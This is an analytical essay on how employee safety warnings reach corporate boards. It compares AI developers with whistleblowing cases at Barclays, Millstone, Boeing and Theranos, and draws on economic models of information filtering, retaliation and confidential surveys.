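A channel that worked well would produce few news stories. Suppose the researcher wrote to a director, the director asked for a second test, and the company delayed the launch by a month. The researcher would have no reason to call a journalist, and the company might describe the delay as extra safety work. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI's decision to postpone GPT-6.1 Astra began this way or whether executives made it without hearing from any worried employee.

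The known cases therefore overrepresent failures, as well as people who lost their jobs or had already decided to leave. They cannot show how often directors act on a concern or how often companies punish the person who raised it. Some failures also stay hidden, because an employee may drop a concern after a bad meeting with her manager, sign a settlement that forbids her to discuss it, or keep quiet because she still hopes to collect valuable equity.

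Even in the famous cases, the public knows least about what the directors did. It knows much more about Sutskever's memo than about most of the other cases because a court made him testify under oath. Neither the director who spoke with Balesni nor the directors who read Aschenbrenner's memo have given a public account.

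## Cases and rules in banking, nuclear power, aviation and blood testing

Regulators and courts have uncovered much more about how boards in older high-risk industries handled warnings than anyone has about AI developers' boards. The best-documented cases come from the bank Barclays, the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, the aircraft maker Boeing and the blood-testing company Theranos. At Barclays and Theranos, the channel failed even though the warning reached a director directly.

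### The whistleblowers' champion

British banks and insurers must put one senior person in charge of their whistleblowing system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, calls this person the whistleblowers' champion. Under *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, the champion oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's procedures, including those that protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The FCA expects firms to choose a non-executive director as champion, if they have one, and to give that director access to independent legal advice.

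The champion does not have to receive reports. When the FCA consulted firms on the role, most respondents supported it, but many objected that some proposed tasks did not suit a non-executive director, and the FCA adjusted the role. A bank's compliance staff can therefore still read and sort every report, but a named director has to answer for how that process works. In English hospitals, by contrast, speaking-up guardians hear concerns themselves.

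The rules cover breaches of law and company policy, as well as behaviour likely to harm the firm's reputation or financial well-being. A rule like this would cover the researcher's concern in the pathogen example, because a company that releases a dangerous model based on a weak test is risking its reputation.

A bank's board must receive a report at least once a year on how well the whistleblowing system works. The bank must also promptly tell the Financial Conduct Authority if it contests and loses a whistleblower's retaliation claim at an employment tribunal. Its settlement agreements must make clear that workers can still make legally protected disclosures, and it may not ask departing workers to declare that they know of nothing to disclose. No AI developer has a comparable duty to report lost retaliation cases to a regulator.

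### Barclays and the letter to its chairman

On June 21, 2016, a Barclays director received an anonymous letter addressed to the chairman and signed "John Q. Public". The letter raised personal concerns about a senior banker Barclays had recently hired and questioned how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. The writer claimed to represent a long-term institutional shareholder and to have copied in other directors, but not Staley.

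The letter had reached the board unfiltered, but Staley had a copy within two days, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018). He spoke to the board about the letter, defended the hire and emailed a copy to a friend outside the bank. On June 24, Barclays' New York office received a second letter raising similar concerns, this time from people who described themselves as employees.

Staley thought the allegations were malicious and part of a campaign against his hiring strategy. On June 28 he asked the bank's security department to find out who had written the first letter. The next day, senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him not to try, and he stopped.

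Barclays had already created the role of whistleblowers' champion, which the FCA's new rules required. But on July 5 the chief executive received the monthly report prepared for the champion, which covered a complaint about himself. It briefly described the cases that investigators had opened on the two letters.

Three days later, the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated. On July 11 he told security he had clearance to resume the search. A Barclays employee in the United States obtained the date, time, place and cost of the postage, and security then tried to get video of the person who had bought it. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) reports that Barclays had used a US postal inspector, who helped after being told that the letter was a threat to the bank and might involve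 a crime. The search failed in early August, and the board did not learn of it until early 2017.

British and American regulators described Staley's conduct differently. The FCA accepted that he had misunderstood the July 8 conversation and that he believed the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. It found that he had failed to act with due care, but did not find that he lacked integrity. In the New York regulator's account, as Hamblin summarises it, the head of the whistleblowing team had explicitly urged Staley not to look for the authors and thought he had agreed. Staley resumed the search three days later. The compliance department made no written record of its warnings, so it is hard to tell whether he misunderstood or ignored them.

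The regulators also disagreed about whether Staley had tried to trace one letter or both. The FCA found that he had tried to identify only the author of the first, because he recognised that the second might come from employees. But according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*, the New York investigation found that he had told the head of security to look for the writer of both.

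Staley had some grounds for his position, since Barclays' policy then protected only employees and the first writer claimed to represent a shareholder. The bank's investigators later found nothing to substantiate the allegations. But Staley was both a subject of the complaint and a witness, so he should not have been deciding whether the writer deserved protection. He also thought the same people had probably written both letters, so finding the first writer might have exposed the employees who wrote the second.

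The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined Staley a combined £642,430. That was about 14 percent of his annual pay as the FCA calculated it. Barclays took back £500,000 of his bonus but kept him as chief executive. New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million. (The FCA later barred Staley from senior roles over an unrelated matter, as its *Final Notice* (2025) records.)

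The British regulators also made Barclays report to them every year until the end of 2020. According to the FCA, these reports had to include any whistleblowing case against a senior manager and any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter. The bank's champions had to vouch personally for the system. That gave them a reason to ask awkward questions, because signing without checking would risk their own standing with the regulator.

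New York's regulator blamed the board too. Barclays' annual training on whistleblowing was supposed to cover everyone, but the bank had exempted the directors and most senior managers, who had handled the first letter. According to Orrick (2018), Barclays later adopted procedures to keep a report from reaching the person it concerns, and to recognise a whistleblower's report even when it arrives outside the official channel. Mayer Brown (2019) lists ten elements of an effective whistleblowing programme from New York's guidance, including procedures for conflicts of interest.

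AI developers have not published anything as specific, and SB 53 does not require them to withhold a report from the officer accused in it. A director at OpenAI or Anthropic who received a letter like the one at Barclays might forward it to the legal department without thinking, and the chief executive could have it two days later.

### Millstone's failed concerns programme

US nuclear plants face stricter rules against retaliation than AI developers do, and a federal regulator enforces them. One regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids the companies that run the plants and their contractors from punishing employees who report possible violations of nuclear safety requirements. It protects employees whether they tell their employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants. An employee can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor, and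 the NRC can separately fine the company or suspend its licence.

Nuclear rules also turn many technical disputes into questions of compliance. They require a company to identify and correct conditions that reduce the quality of safety equipment, so an engineer who finds a faulty test usually has a rule to cite. The AI researcher in the pathogen example instead has to argue that her colleagues' weak test violated a framework her own company wrote.

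Most plants also have an employee concerns programme, a team outside the normal chain of command that takes and investigates safety concerns. In 2021, a senior executive at Dominion Energy, Millstone's current owner, claimed that every nuclear plant had one and added that employees could also go directly to the NRC (The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021).

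Millstone had a concerns programme in the early 1990s, but it didn't work. George Galatis, an engineer there, spent years objecting to how the plant handled spent fuel when refuelling the oldest of its three reactors. He petitioned the NRC in August 1995. That autumn, NRC investigators found possible violations in the plant's refuelling practices. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were out of operation, and in June the NRC classed them as plants that could not restart without its permission.

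Northeast Nuclear Energy had known for years that employees were afraid to speak. An internal group reported in August 1991 that staff and managers did not trust or respect one another. Later reviews found that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns, and that the company had not carried out earlier recommendations effectively. The NRC's own review of ten years of complaints found that employees had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the regulator, a sign that they had little faith in the company's programme.

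In May 1996, after the reactors had shut down, the nuclear committee of the company's board set up a team to assess the nuclear programme. It is unclear whether the committee had seen the earlier reviews. If it had, its members knew that employees were afraid and did too little about it. Otherwise, managers had kept five years of bad news from the directors who needed it.

### What the Millstone overseers measured

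On October 24, 1996, the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* barred the company from restarting any reactor until it had a plan for handling employees' concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an outside organisation, subject to the NRC's approval, to oversee the plan. NRC officials blamed the work environment and management failures for the continuing problems (NRC, 1996).

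The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC set conditions to keep the firm independent. None of its staff could have previously worked on the activities they would oversee. Its contract barred it from working for the company for 12 months after the order ended, so that it could not win more business with flattering reports. At least once a quarter, it had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so that managers could not edit them before the NRC saw them.

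Employees could take concerns to the overseers, who first encouraged them to tell the company or the NRC. If an employee refused, the overseers had to pass the concern directly to the NRC. They had to protect the employee's identity but could not withhold it from the NRC.

Little Harbor measured the plant against 12 attributes of an ideal safety culture. It held structured interviews with employees in summer 1997 and February 1998, watched daily work and checked how the company handled individual concerns (Callan, 1998, *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*). It also judged whether the company had met its own four criteria for a restart.

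The company increased the concerns programme's staff from three or four people to about 25. Trained interviewers wrote down each concern, and others assessed its importance and investigated it. A panel of about 16 employee volunteers monitored the programme.

The company also set up an Executive Review Board to check for retaliation before a manager could reprimand an employee in writing, demote them or dismiss them. The board reviewed action against contractors too. An AI developer could copy this arrangement fairly cheaply. If OpenAI had put a similar review under an independent director, that director would have seen the company's evidence before it dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026.

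In summer 1997, when the overseers were already on site, the company faced a new case of possible retaliation against employees who worked on motor-operated valves. The company and Little Harbor both investigated, and the case was still the subject of enforcement action in 1999. But NRC staff were satisfied with the company's response, and the commission authorised one reactor, Unit 3, to restart in June 1998, more than two years after it had shut down.

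Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, recommended that the NRC lift the order. He cited indicators including the backlog of cases, the number of retaliation complaints, the speed of investigations and the number of allegations that employees took to the NRC. Those allegations had fallen substantially over four or five months. In surveys and interviews, the overwhelming majority of employees said they were willing to raise concerns, and most of those who had used the programme said they would use it again.

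The fall in allegations is better evidence than such counts usually are, because outsiders whose earlier findings had been critical had also interviewed staff. But four or five months is a short period, and managers knew the regulator was watching. Travers himself acknowledged "some fragility" in the programmes.

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that four of the five commissioners agreed to lift the order that March. Chairman Shirley Jackson disagreed, in part because she wanted the outside audits to remain compulsory, while her colleagues accepted the company's promise to continue them. Her objection seems sound because the company had failed for years to carry out its own recommendations, although closer NRC inspection reduced the risk.

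The NRC and the overseers did much of this work in public. NRC officials counted about a dozen open meetings near the plant since May 1997. An AI developer would find such meetings harder to hold, because discussing a disputed test in public might reveal how to misuse a model. It could still publish the results of staff surveys.

Before 1996, the NRC had inspected Millstone, confirmed many of the employees' concerns and penalised the company, with little effect. The company changed after it could no longer operate its reactors. The concerns programme, the interviews and the review of dismissals may each have helped, but their effects are hard to separate from the pressure of a shutdown that lasted more than two years.

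### Delaware's duty of oversight

Directors of a Delaware company can be personally liable if they make no real effort to learn about its most serious risks. Boeing, Anthropic and OpenAI Group are all Delaware corporations. The rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, and the state's Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006).

Stockholders who bring a Caremark claim must show that directors either set up no system to inform the board about compliance and risk, or set one up and consciously ignored it. In either case, the stockholders must prove bad faith. Directors who tried but did a poor job are not liable, so these claims rarely succeed.

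*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty stricter for companies whose survival depends on one kind of safety. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a board-level system for monitoring "mission critical" risks. Blue Bell's lawyers cited government inspections of its plants and managers' discussions of operations with the board, but the court did not consider these sufficient.

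At a company that trains frontier models, the risk of catastrophic misuse could well count as mission critical. If so, directors who never ask how they would hear about a failed safety test are taking a legal risk as well as a practical one. But usually only stockholders can enforce the duty, and directors could satisfy it with regular briefings from managers, even if none mentioned the researcher's report.

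In the McDonald's litigation of 2023, the Court of Chancery ruled that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs upwards. A vice-president who deliberately kept such a warning off a slide could in theory be liable, but an executive who sincerely thought the researcher was wrong probably would not be.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

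Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. Stockholders then sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf.

In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead. At that stage she had to accept the stockholders' allegations as true, but the allegations drew heavily on Boeing's own board records. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk mainly as a financial matter, and the full board did not discuss safety regularly. Managers chose when to tell directors about safety, and mostly gave them good news.

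Zurn also noted that safety concerns known to managers had not reached the board. Employees had questioned the aircraft's safety internally, but Boeing had no system for bringing their concerns to the directors. The lack of such a system contributed to her conclusion that the stockholders had described a board that made no good-faith effort to oversee safety. A missing channel can therefore count against directors in court, although Zurn did not rule that every company needs one.

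Ed Pierson, a former manager at Boeing's 737 factory, did write to the directors. He told a House committee in December 2019 that before the first crash he had warned the head of the 737 programme about exhausted workers and production errors. After that crash, he wrote to the chief executive and, in February 2019, to the board. The second crash followed less than a month later. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to other causes, including the design of MCAS, so a prompt reply to Pierson might not have prevented the second. But his letter gave the directors a reason to start asking about safety themselves.

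The directors settled in November 2021 without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to add another director with experience in aviation or product safety, to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, and to publish annual reports on safety. It also agreed to an ombudsperson programme for employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These employees work for Boeing but represent the regulator, so they are under particular pressure when a certification threatens to delay deliveries.

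The ombudsperson would not have helped a factory manager like Pierson, who did not certify aircraft and so would have needed another channel. Boeing had already created a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019 and had an internal reporting system, Speak Up, open to employees throughout the company.

### Confidential reporting and fear at Boeing

Federal rules now require aircraft manufacturers to have a confidential system in which employees can raise safety concerns, report hazards and propose improvements without fear of reprisal. In April 2024 the FAA extended 14 CFR Part 5, its rules on safety management systems, from airlines to companies that both design and produce aircraft. These companies must send the FAA a summary of the employee reports every six months.

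The rule covers hazards as well as breaches, so a concern like the researcher's would qualify. It does not require a company to give the reports to its directors. But the FAA can compare a manufacturer's summaries with its own inspections, which makes it harder for managers to hide a persistent problem. SB 53 has no comparable requirement.

Boeing's experience suggests that employees may distrust a reporting system even after the board has taken an interest in it. After the crashes, Congress required an independent panel to examine the company's safety culture. Its report, published in February 2024, drew on more than 4,000 pages of documents and over 250 interviews. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees, some of whom doubted that Boeing would protect people who reported problems. Employees were also confused about which of several reporting systems to use.

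Boeing had reduced opportunities to interfere with the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA by restructuring their management. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and who would be laid off first. Such decisions are harder to challenge than a dismissal because the manager can nearly always give another reason for them.

Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had removed the plug at the factory and had not put back the bolts that held it. Boeing later said that employees had filed over 500 percent more Speak Up reports in the first two months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. Employees may have trusted the system more after managers encouraged them to use it, or they may have been more alarmed.

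Pressure on certification staff also continued after Boeing agreed to create the ombudsperson programme. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in penalties for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who acted for the FAA, to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the colleague had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

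The legal pressure on Boeing then eased. In October 2025 the FAA let the company raise production of the 737 MAX from 38 to 42 aircraft a month. In November a federal judge granted the government's request to dismiss the criminal fraud case over the crashes, though he criticised the government's agreement with Boeing as too weak to protect the public. In that agreement, Boeing had promised to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, and to hire a compliance consultant rather than accept an independent monitor.

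Boeing was still in transition in 2026, since manufacturers have until May 2027 to fully implement the required safety management system. It is too early to judge whether the confidential reporting rule has made employees less afraid.

### A director who did not believe his grandson

Theranos claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, had an unusually direct route to its board because his grandfather, former US secretary of state George Shultz, was a director.

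Tyler Shultz saw the company's devices give inconsistent results and thought it was presenting its quality checks misleadingly. In early 2014 he wrote under a false name to New York State's health department, which told him the practice he described was not allowed. In April he emailed his analysis to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes. Sunny Balwani, the company's president and Holmes's partner, replied contemptuously, and Shultz resigned.

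He also took his concerns to his grandfather. According to *Bad Blood* (Carreyrou, 2018), which grew out of the author's reporting for *The Wall Street Journal*, George Shultz believed that Tyler was wrong. Holmes had been telling him, falsely, that medical helicopters and operating theatres already used the devices. Erika Cheung, a colleague who shared Tyler's doubts, went with him to see George Shultz but could not persuade him either.

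George Shultz had no reason to doubt his grandson Tyler's motives, and Tyler could explain the evidence to him in person and at length. But Shultz had no expertise in laboratory testing, and Holmes, the chief executive he admired, vouched for the technology. He could have asked an independent laboratory to run the same blood samples on a Theranos device and on a standard machine. The test would have cost very little compared with what investors had put into the company, and he would not have had to choose between Holmes and Tyler.

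Earlier directors had been more receptive. In 2008 two executives told the board that Holmes had given it unrealistic revenue forecasts. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in a meeting of about two hours. Like OpenAI's board in 2023, they acted on a warning and then reversed themselves, but at Theranos, Holmes dismissed both executives a few weeks later.

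By late 2013, Holmes also controlled more than 99 percent of the shareholder votes, so George Shultz could not have outvoted her even if he had been fully convinced. He could have resigned publicly or gone to a regulator, either of which would have damaged a company that relied on its famous directors for credibility.

His grandfather's position again gave Tyler Shultz little protection after he became a source for Carreyrou's articles. Theranos identified him, and its lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house. His parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees.

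The government's laboratory inspectors succeeded where the board had failed. US law requires clinical laboratories to hold a federal certificate and allows inspectors to check their work. Cheung wrote to the responsible agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, in September 2015, and inspectors visited that autumn. By January 2016 they had concluded that problems at the company's California laboratory posed an immediate danger to patients. In July the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

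Cheung only had to give the inspectors enough reason to look at records that Theranos could not lawfully withhold, not convince them that the company was dishonest.

### How the four cases compare with AI developers

| Company | What happened to the warning | Main failure | Who forced a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | A director received it, and the chief executive had a copy within two days | The subject of the complaint tried to expose the reporter | British and New York financial regulators |
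| Millstone | Employees told managers and eventually the NRC | Managers punished reporters and did not follow up their own reviews | The NRC, by keeping the reactors shut |
| Boeing | Internal complaints stopped with managers; a former manager later wrote to the board | The board had no regular route for safety concerns | Stockholders, Congress and the FAA |
| Theranos | An employee told a director in person | The director believed the chief executive and did not order a test | Laboratory inspectors and the press |

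AI developers have most of the same weaknesses. Their directors also depend on the chief executive for information, and at Meta, as at Theranos, the chief executive controls most of the votes. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring faced the same pressure to stay on schedule as Boeing's certification staff.

Directors of AI developers also face a harder technical question. A laboratory can run the same blood sample twice, and an inspector can check whether a valve works. But the pathogen researcher's colleagues might repeat the test with better tools and still disagree about whether the result would matter to a real attacker. A director therefore has more reason than George Shultz did to ask an independent specialist for an answer, though the specialist is less likely to give a clear one.

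The largest difference is that AI developers in the United States do not need a licence to operate, and no federal regulator sends inspectors to examine how they test their models. California's attorney general can sue under SB 53 but cannot make a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The EU's AI Office is closer to such a regulator, since it can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can restrict the model in serious cases, but it has never had resident inspectors like those at US nuclear plants.

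Outside evaluators such as METR have the technical knowledge that a board lacks, but the developer decides how much they can see. The NRC's overseers at Millstone, by contrast, had unrestricted access to the site, and the company could not end their work without the NRC's agreement.

When a board disbelieves an employee at a bank, nuclear plant, aircraft factory or laboratory, she can take her evidence to a regulator with the power to check it. An employee at an AI developer in the United States may have to persuade a director who cannot check the evidence himself, and then rely on him to find somebody who can. Regulators with inspection powers can still fail. The NRC's fines had not changed practices at Millstone before 1996, and the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to certify much of the 737 MAX.

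## Theory: why bad news is filtered and what a bypass changes

Suppose four managers stand between an employee and the board, and each passes on a concern he receives with probability 0.8. The concern reaches the directors with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The directors would miss more than half of the bad news even though each manager passes on most of what he hears. For 90 percent of concerns to reach the board, each manager would have to pass on more than 97 percent.

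This calculation gives each manager the same chance of passing on a concern, but a later manager may be more willing to pass on one that a colleague has already endorsed. If all four applied the same standard, any concern that satisfied the first would satisfy the rest, and 80 percent would get through. The 20 percent blocked would always be the same kind of concern, such as those that threaten a launch date.

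Delays also add up. If four managers each take four days to read a concern and decide what to do, it reaches the board after 16 days, two days more than the researcher in the pathogen example has.

A bypass helps only if employees know when to use it. If half of the employees whose concerns had stalled wrote to a director, the share of concerns that reached the board would rise from 41 to about 70 percent. But the researcher never saw the vice-president's slide, so she may think the directors have already read her warning.

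Some managers also gain from silence. Friebel (2004), in *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms*, studied division managers who could expose top executives for manipulating earnings and so had to be given something to keep quiet. In his analysis, manipulation is more likely in flatter hierarchies, so a company cannot rely on removing layers of management to solve the problem. At an AI developer, a manager may keep quiet without being offered anything, because his shares already give him a reason to want a launch to go ahead.

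### What triage saves and what it loses

If every concern reaches the board, directors spend most of their reading time on reports that aren't serious. Suppose employees file 200 reports a year, of which 10 are serious, and the staff who sort them pass on 90 percent of the serious reports and 10 percent of the rest. The directors then receive 28 reports, 9 of them serious, and never see the tenth serious one. About a third of what they read is serious, compared with a twentieth if they read everything. At two hours a report, they spend 56 hours instead of 400.

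Directors who read all 200 might miss some of the 10 serious ones. If fatigue led them to recognise only 70 percent of those, they would find seven. If triage lost one serious concern but left directors only 28 to read, and they recognised 90 percent of the remaining serious ones, they would find about eight. Sorting can therefore increase the number of serious concerns that directors act on.

It also matters which serious reports are lost. Suppose eight of them concern ordinary technical faults and two challenge a decision by a senior executive. Staff who answer to that executive might pass on all eight technical reports but only one of the other two. They would still have passed on 90 percent, but the lost report would be one that most needed to bypass management. If the directors read a random 20 of the 172 rejected reports, they would have only a 12 percent chance of finding it. They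 would do better to receive every report that challenges a senior executive, without staff sorting them first, as long as there were not too many.

These numbers are invented, and no developer has published enough about its own reports to replace them. Even with better data, the number of serious concerns would be hard to establish, because specialists may disagree about which ones are serious.

### Why a firm might forbid employees to go over a manager's head

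Companies often tell employees to follow the chain of command, and the usual explanation is that senior people have little time. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) instead explains the rule by its effect on hiring and training. If a subordinate can tell top management that she is better than her boss, the boss has a reason not to hire or train anyone that good.

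An earlier version, Friebel and Raith (2001), sets out the model in full. Top management appoints a manager without knowing whether he is good. He then recruits and trains a subordinate, and the two work on a project that either succeeds or fails. If the subordinate is good and the manager is not, she can prove it, but her message reaches top management only with some probability, which represents how open the firm is. Top management can then keep the manager, replace him with an outsider, or promote her into his job.

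Suppose a weak manager's project succeeds 40 percent of the time with a strong subordinate and 20 percent of the time with a weak one. He keeps his job if the project succeeds and nobody exposes him. Under a strict chain of command, he prefers a strong subordinate, who doubles his chance of keeping his job from 20 to 40 percent. If communication is completely open, a strong subordinate always exposes him and his chance falls to zero, while a weak one still gives him 20 percent. With these numbers, he prefers a weak subordinate once a strong one's message about him would get through more than half the time.

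The firm can then open a channel to learn about weak managers and still learn nothing, because those managers have hired people who have nothing to report. Friebel and Raith proved that a strict chain of command is more profitable than complete openness under three conditions: top management has no control over hiring, openness has no other benefit, and the future matters no more than the present. Outside those conditions, either full openness or something in between can be best.

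Openness has another benefit at an AI developer. Directors who learn that a pathogen test was too short can order a better one, whether or not the researcher would make a better manager than her boss. Friebel and Raith included such benefits in their model and found that the larger they are, the more open the firm should be. The firm should also be more open if it supervises hiring closely, or if managers earn only a little more than their subordinates and so have less to lose.

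The model's other assumptions fit AI developers less well. It assumes that the subordinate wants her manager's job and is qualified for it, and that her message is about which of them is better. The researcher wants the company to repeat a test and may not want to manage anyone.

Her manager may still see a threat. Friebel and Raith gave the example of a subordinate who recommends one investment, sees her manager choose another, and later produces memos proving she was right. The researcher's email about the biology test could also be used to show that her manager was wrong if the model turned out to be dangerous. A manager who expected employees to take such emails to directors might recruit testers who raise fewer objections, or keep the most critical ones away from important tests. Directors would then receive fewer warnings and might conclude that the tests had improved.

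Friebel and Raith's evidence that managers behave this way is mostly indirect. They cite management textbooks that warn of resentment among bypassed managers, and a survey of 305 firms in which only 9 percent let subordinates appraise their superiors. This evidence is consistent with their theory, but firms might also avoid such appraisals because they take time or because popular managers are not always good managers.

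They also considered ways to make a subordinate less threatening. A firm could refuse to promote anyone directly into her boss's job, but it might still dismiss a boss who looked incompetent. It could pay severance to a manager who loses his job despite good results, but this becomes too expensive when managers earn much more than their subordinates. Directors who receive a safety concern can make it less threatening at less expense by asking about the test rather than the manager. He would have less to fear from a second test than from an inquiry into his judgement, although a bad result might still embarrass him.

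The argument is therefore much stronger against a channel for every complaint about a manager than against one for serious safety concerns. It also gives directors a reason to watch who joins and leaves the testing teams after they open a channel.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

A chief executive can filter information too. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2007) start from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, who holds much of the information they need. If he tells them more, they give better advice, but they also know better when to overrule him.

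Suppose a chief executive gains 3 units from good advice and loses 10 units if the board overrules him. He will share a piece of information if the chance that it leads the board to overrule him is below 30 percent. With a stricter board, that chance is higher, so he keeps more to himself. The directors then give worse advice, and their strictness achieves less because they know less. Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders may sometimes be better off with a board that is friendlier to management.

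The usual response to doubts about a chief executive is to appoint more independent directors. If Adams and Ferreira are right, the chief executive of an AI developer may tell those directors less about failed tests than he told their predecessors.

A channel for employees weakens the argument, since it gives directors information that the chief executive does not control. If he expects them to hear about a weak test anyway, he gains little by hiding it and may prefer to tell them first, with his own explanation. But he could also react by letting fewer employees see the results. The board would then be less likely to hear about them, and anyone who did report would be easier to identify.

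Some of the theory's assumptions hold reasonably well for AI developers. Directors depend heavily on management for technical facts, and chief executives presumably dislike losing control over launches. But chief executives may not value their directors' advice on technical safety, because few directors are specialists. If they don't value it, they have little reason to volunteer bad news even to a friendly board, and making the board friendlier would achieve nothing.

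OpenAI's history does not settle the matter. The theory would explain Altman's silence about the unapproved GPT-4 test if he thought the directors might object, but he may instead have thought the test unimportant or not have known about it.

### When the board's response exposes the reporter

Directors who act on an anonymous report can reveal that somebody wrote it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analysed this problem with three players: a potential wrongdoer, a witness who could report them, and an authority that decides whether to step in. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the witness if the authority acts. They found that an authority that responds too sharply to reports stops receiving useful ones.

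If the directors review a safety test only when an employee reports a problem with it, every review proves that somebody reported. A manager can then tell a researcher that if the board ever asks about the biology test, he will know whom to blame. If she believes him, she stays silent, the board never asks, and he never has to carry out the threat.

Now suppose the directors also review some tests that nobody has complained about. Out of 100 tests, employees report problems with 10. The directors review 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90, so only 8 of their 26 reviews, about 31 percent, follow a report. A manager who punished his staff after every review would usually punish people who had kept quiet. He would lose good employees for no reason and might attract the board's attention. If he didn't punish anyone, his threat would no longer deter employees from reporting.

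Leaving two reported problems unreviewed is a serious risk when one of them could involve a pathogen. The directors can avoid it without making reports easier for the manager to detect, because what the manager can infer depends on how many times more likely a review is after a report than without one. In the example, a report makes a review four times as likely, 80 percent instead of 20 percent. If the directors reviewed all 10 reported tests and a quarter of the others, the ratio would be the same, and the manager would still be only about 31 percent sure that a review followed a report. This would take 32 or 33 reviews instead of 26.

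An AI developer that releases only a few major models a year could go further and have an independent specialist review the tests of every one. Employees could then no longer infer from the fact of a review that somebody had complained, but they might still infer it from the specialist's questions. If he first asked whether the biology testers had enough time, the six people who knew about the problem would realise that one of them had spoken. He could avoid this by placing the question among others about test length, tools and staffing that he asks in every review.

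Chassang and Padró i Miquel assumed that the accused person sees the authority's response but not the report. At Barclays, the chief executive soon had the letter itself, so random reviews would not have concealed it. Random reviews can help only if directors keep the report confidential.

The assumption that retaliation is possible fits American AI developers well, if Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending his memo to directors. Some leaders had already read the memo, so they knew who wrote it.

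In the model, the authority also cannot verify what the reporter tells it. A director can often verify a report by asking somebody to repeat a test. This makes a false report less dangerous to the accused and gives the board more than the reporter's word to act on. But repeating the test is a visible response to the report, so the risk of exposure remains.

Finally, the directors have to choose a policy in advance and keep to it. They may be tempted to cancel the unprompted reviews in a busy year, when specialists are expensive and nobody has complained. If managers noticed, they would know that any remaining review probably followed a report.

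### Heavy penalties and several reporters

When several employees raise a serious concern at once, they spread the risk, but their reports may add less credibility than a board hopes. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) studies a person who may abuse several others, each of whom can report him. If the punishment is very large compared with what he gains from abuse, the reports can become almost uninformative, and abuse can remain common.

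Heavy punishment makes someone who has already abused one person more reluctant to abuse another. A victim can therefore infer that her colleagues were probably not abused and so are less likely to report. This discourages her, because she is more willing to report when she expects others to do the same. Pei and Strulovici propose reducing the punishment as one remedy.

The theory fits cases where a manager pressures individual testers in private. It doesn't fit the pathogen test, because six people saw the same weak result, and a researcher who has reason to worry can infer that her colleagues do too. But the point about punishment may carry over to boards. Directors who think their only serious response is to dismiss the chief executive will want a lot of corroboration first, so each employee has a reason to wait for someone else to supply it. Ordering a second test is a less drastic response,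 and a director can do it after hearing from one person.

### Counting a problem by adding false answers

Directors sometimes need to know how common a problem is rather than who has it. They might ask how many testers have felt pressure to shorten a safety evaluation. In an ordinary survey, a tester who fears retaliation will answer no.

*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) studies hard garbling, in which the survey system randomly changes some answers before recording them. Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether they have felt this pressure, and the 5 who have all say yes. The system keeps every yes but changes each no to a yes with probability 0.2, so it records about 24 yeses, of which 5 are real and about 19 were originally no. If a manager sees a recorded yes, the chance that the employee actually gave that answer is 5 in 24, or about 21 percent,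 so the employee can plausibly say the software changed it.

The directors can still estimate the true rate. If *p* is the share of people with the problem, the expected share of recorded yes answers is *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (recorded share − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

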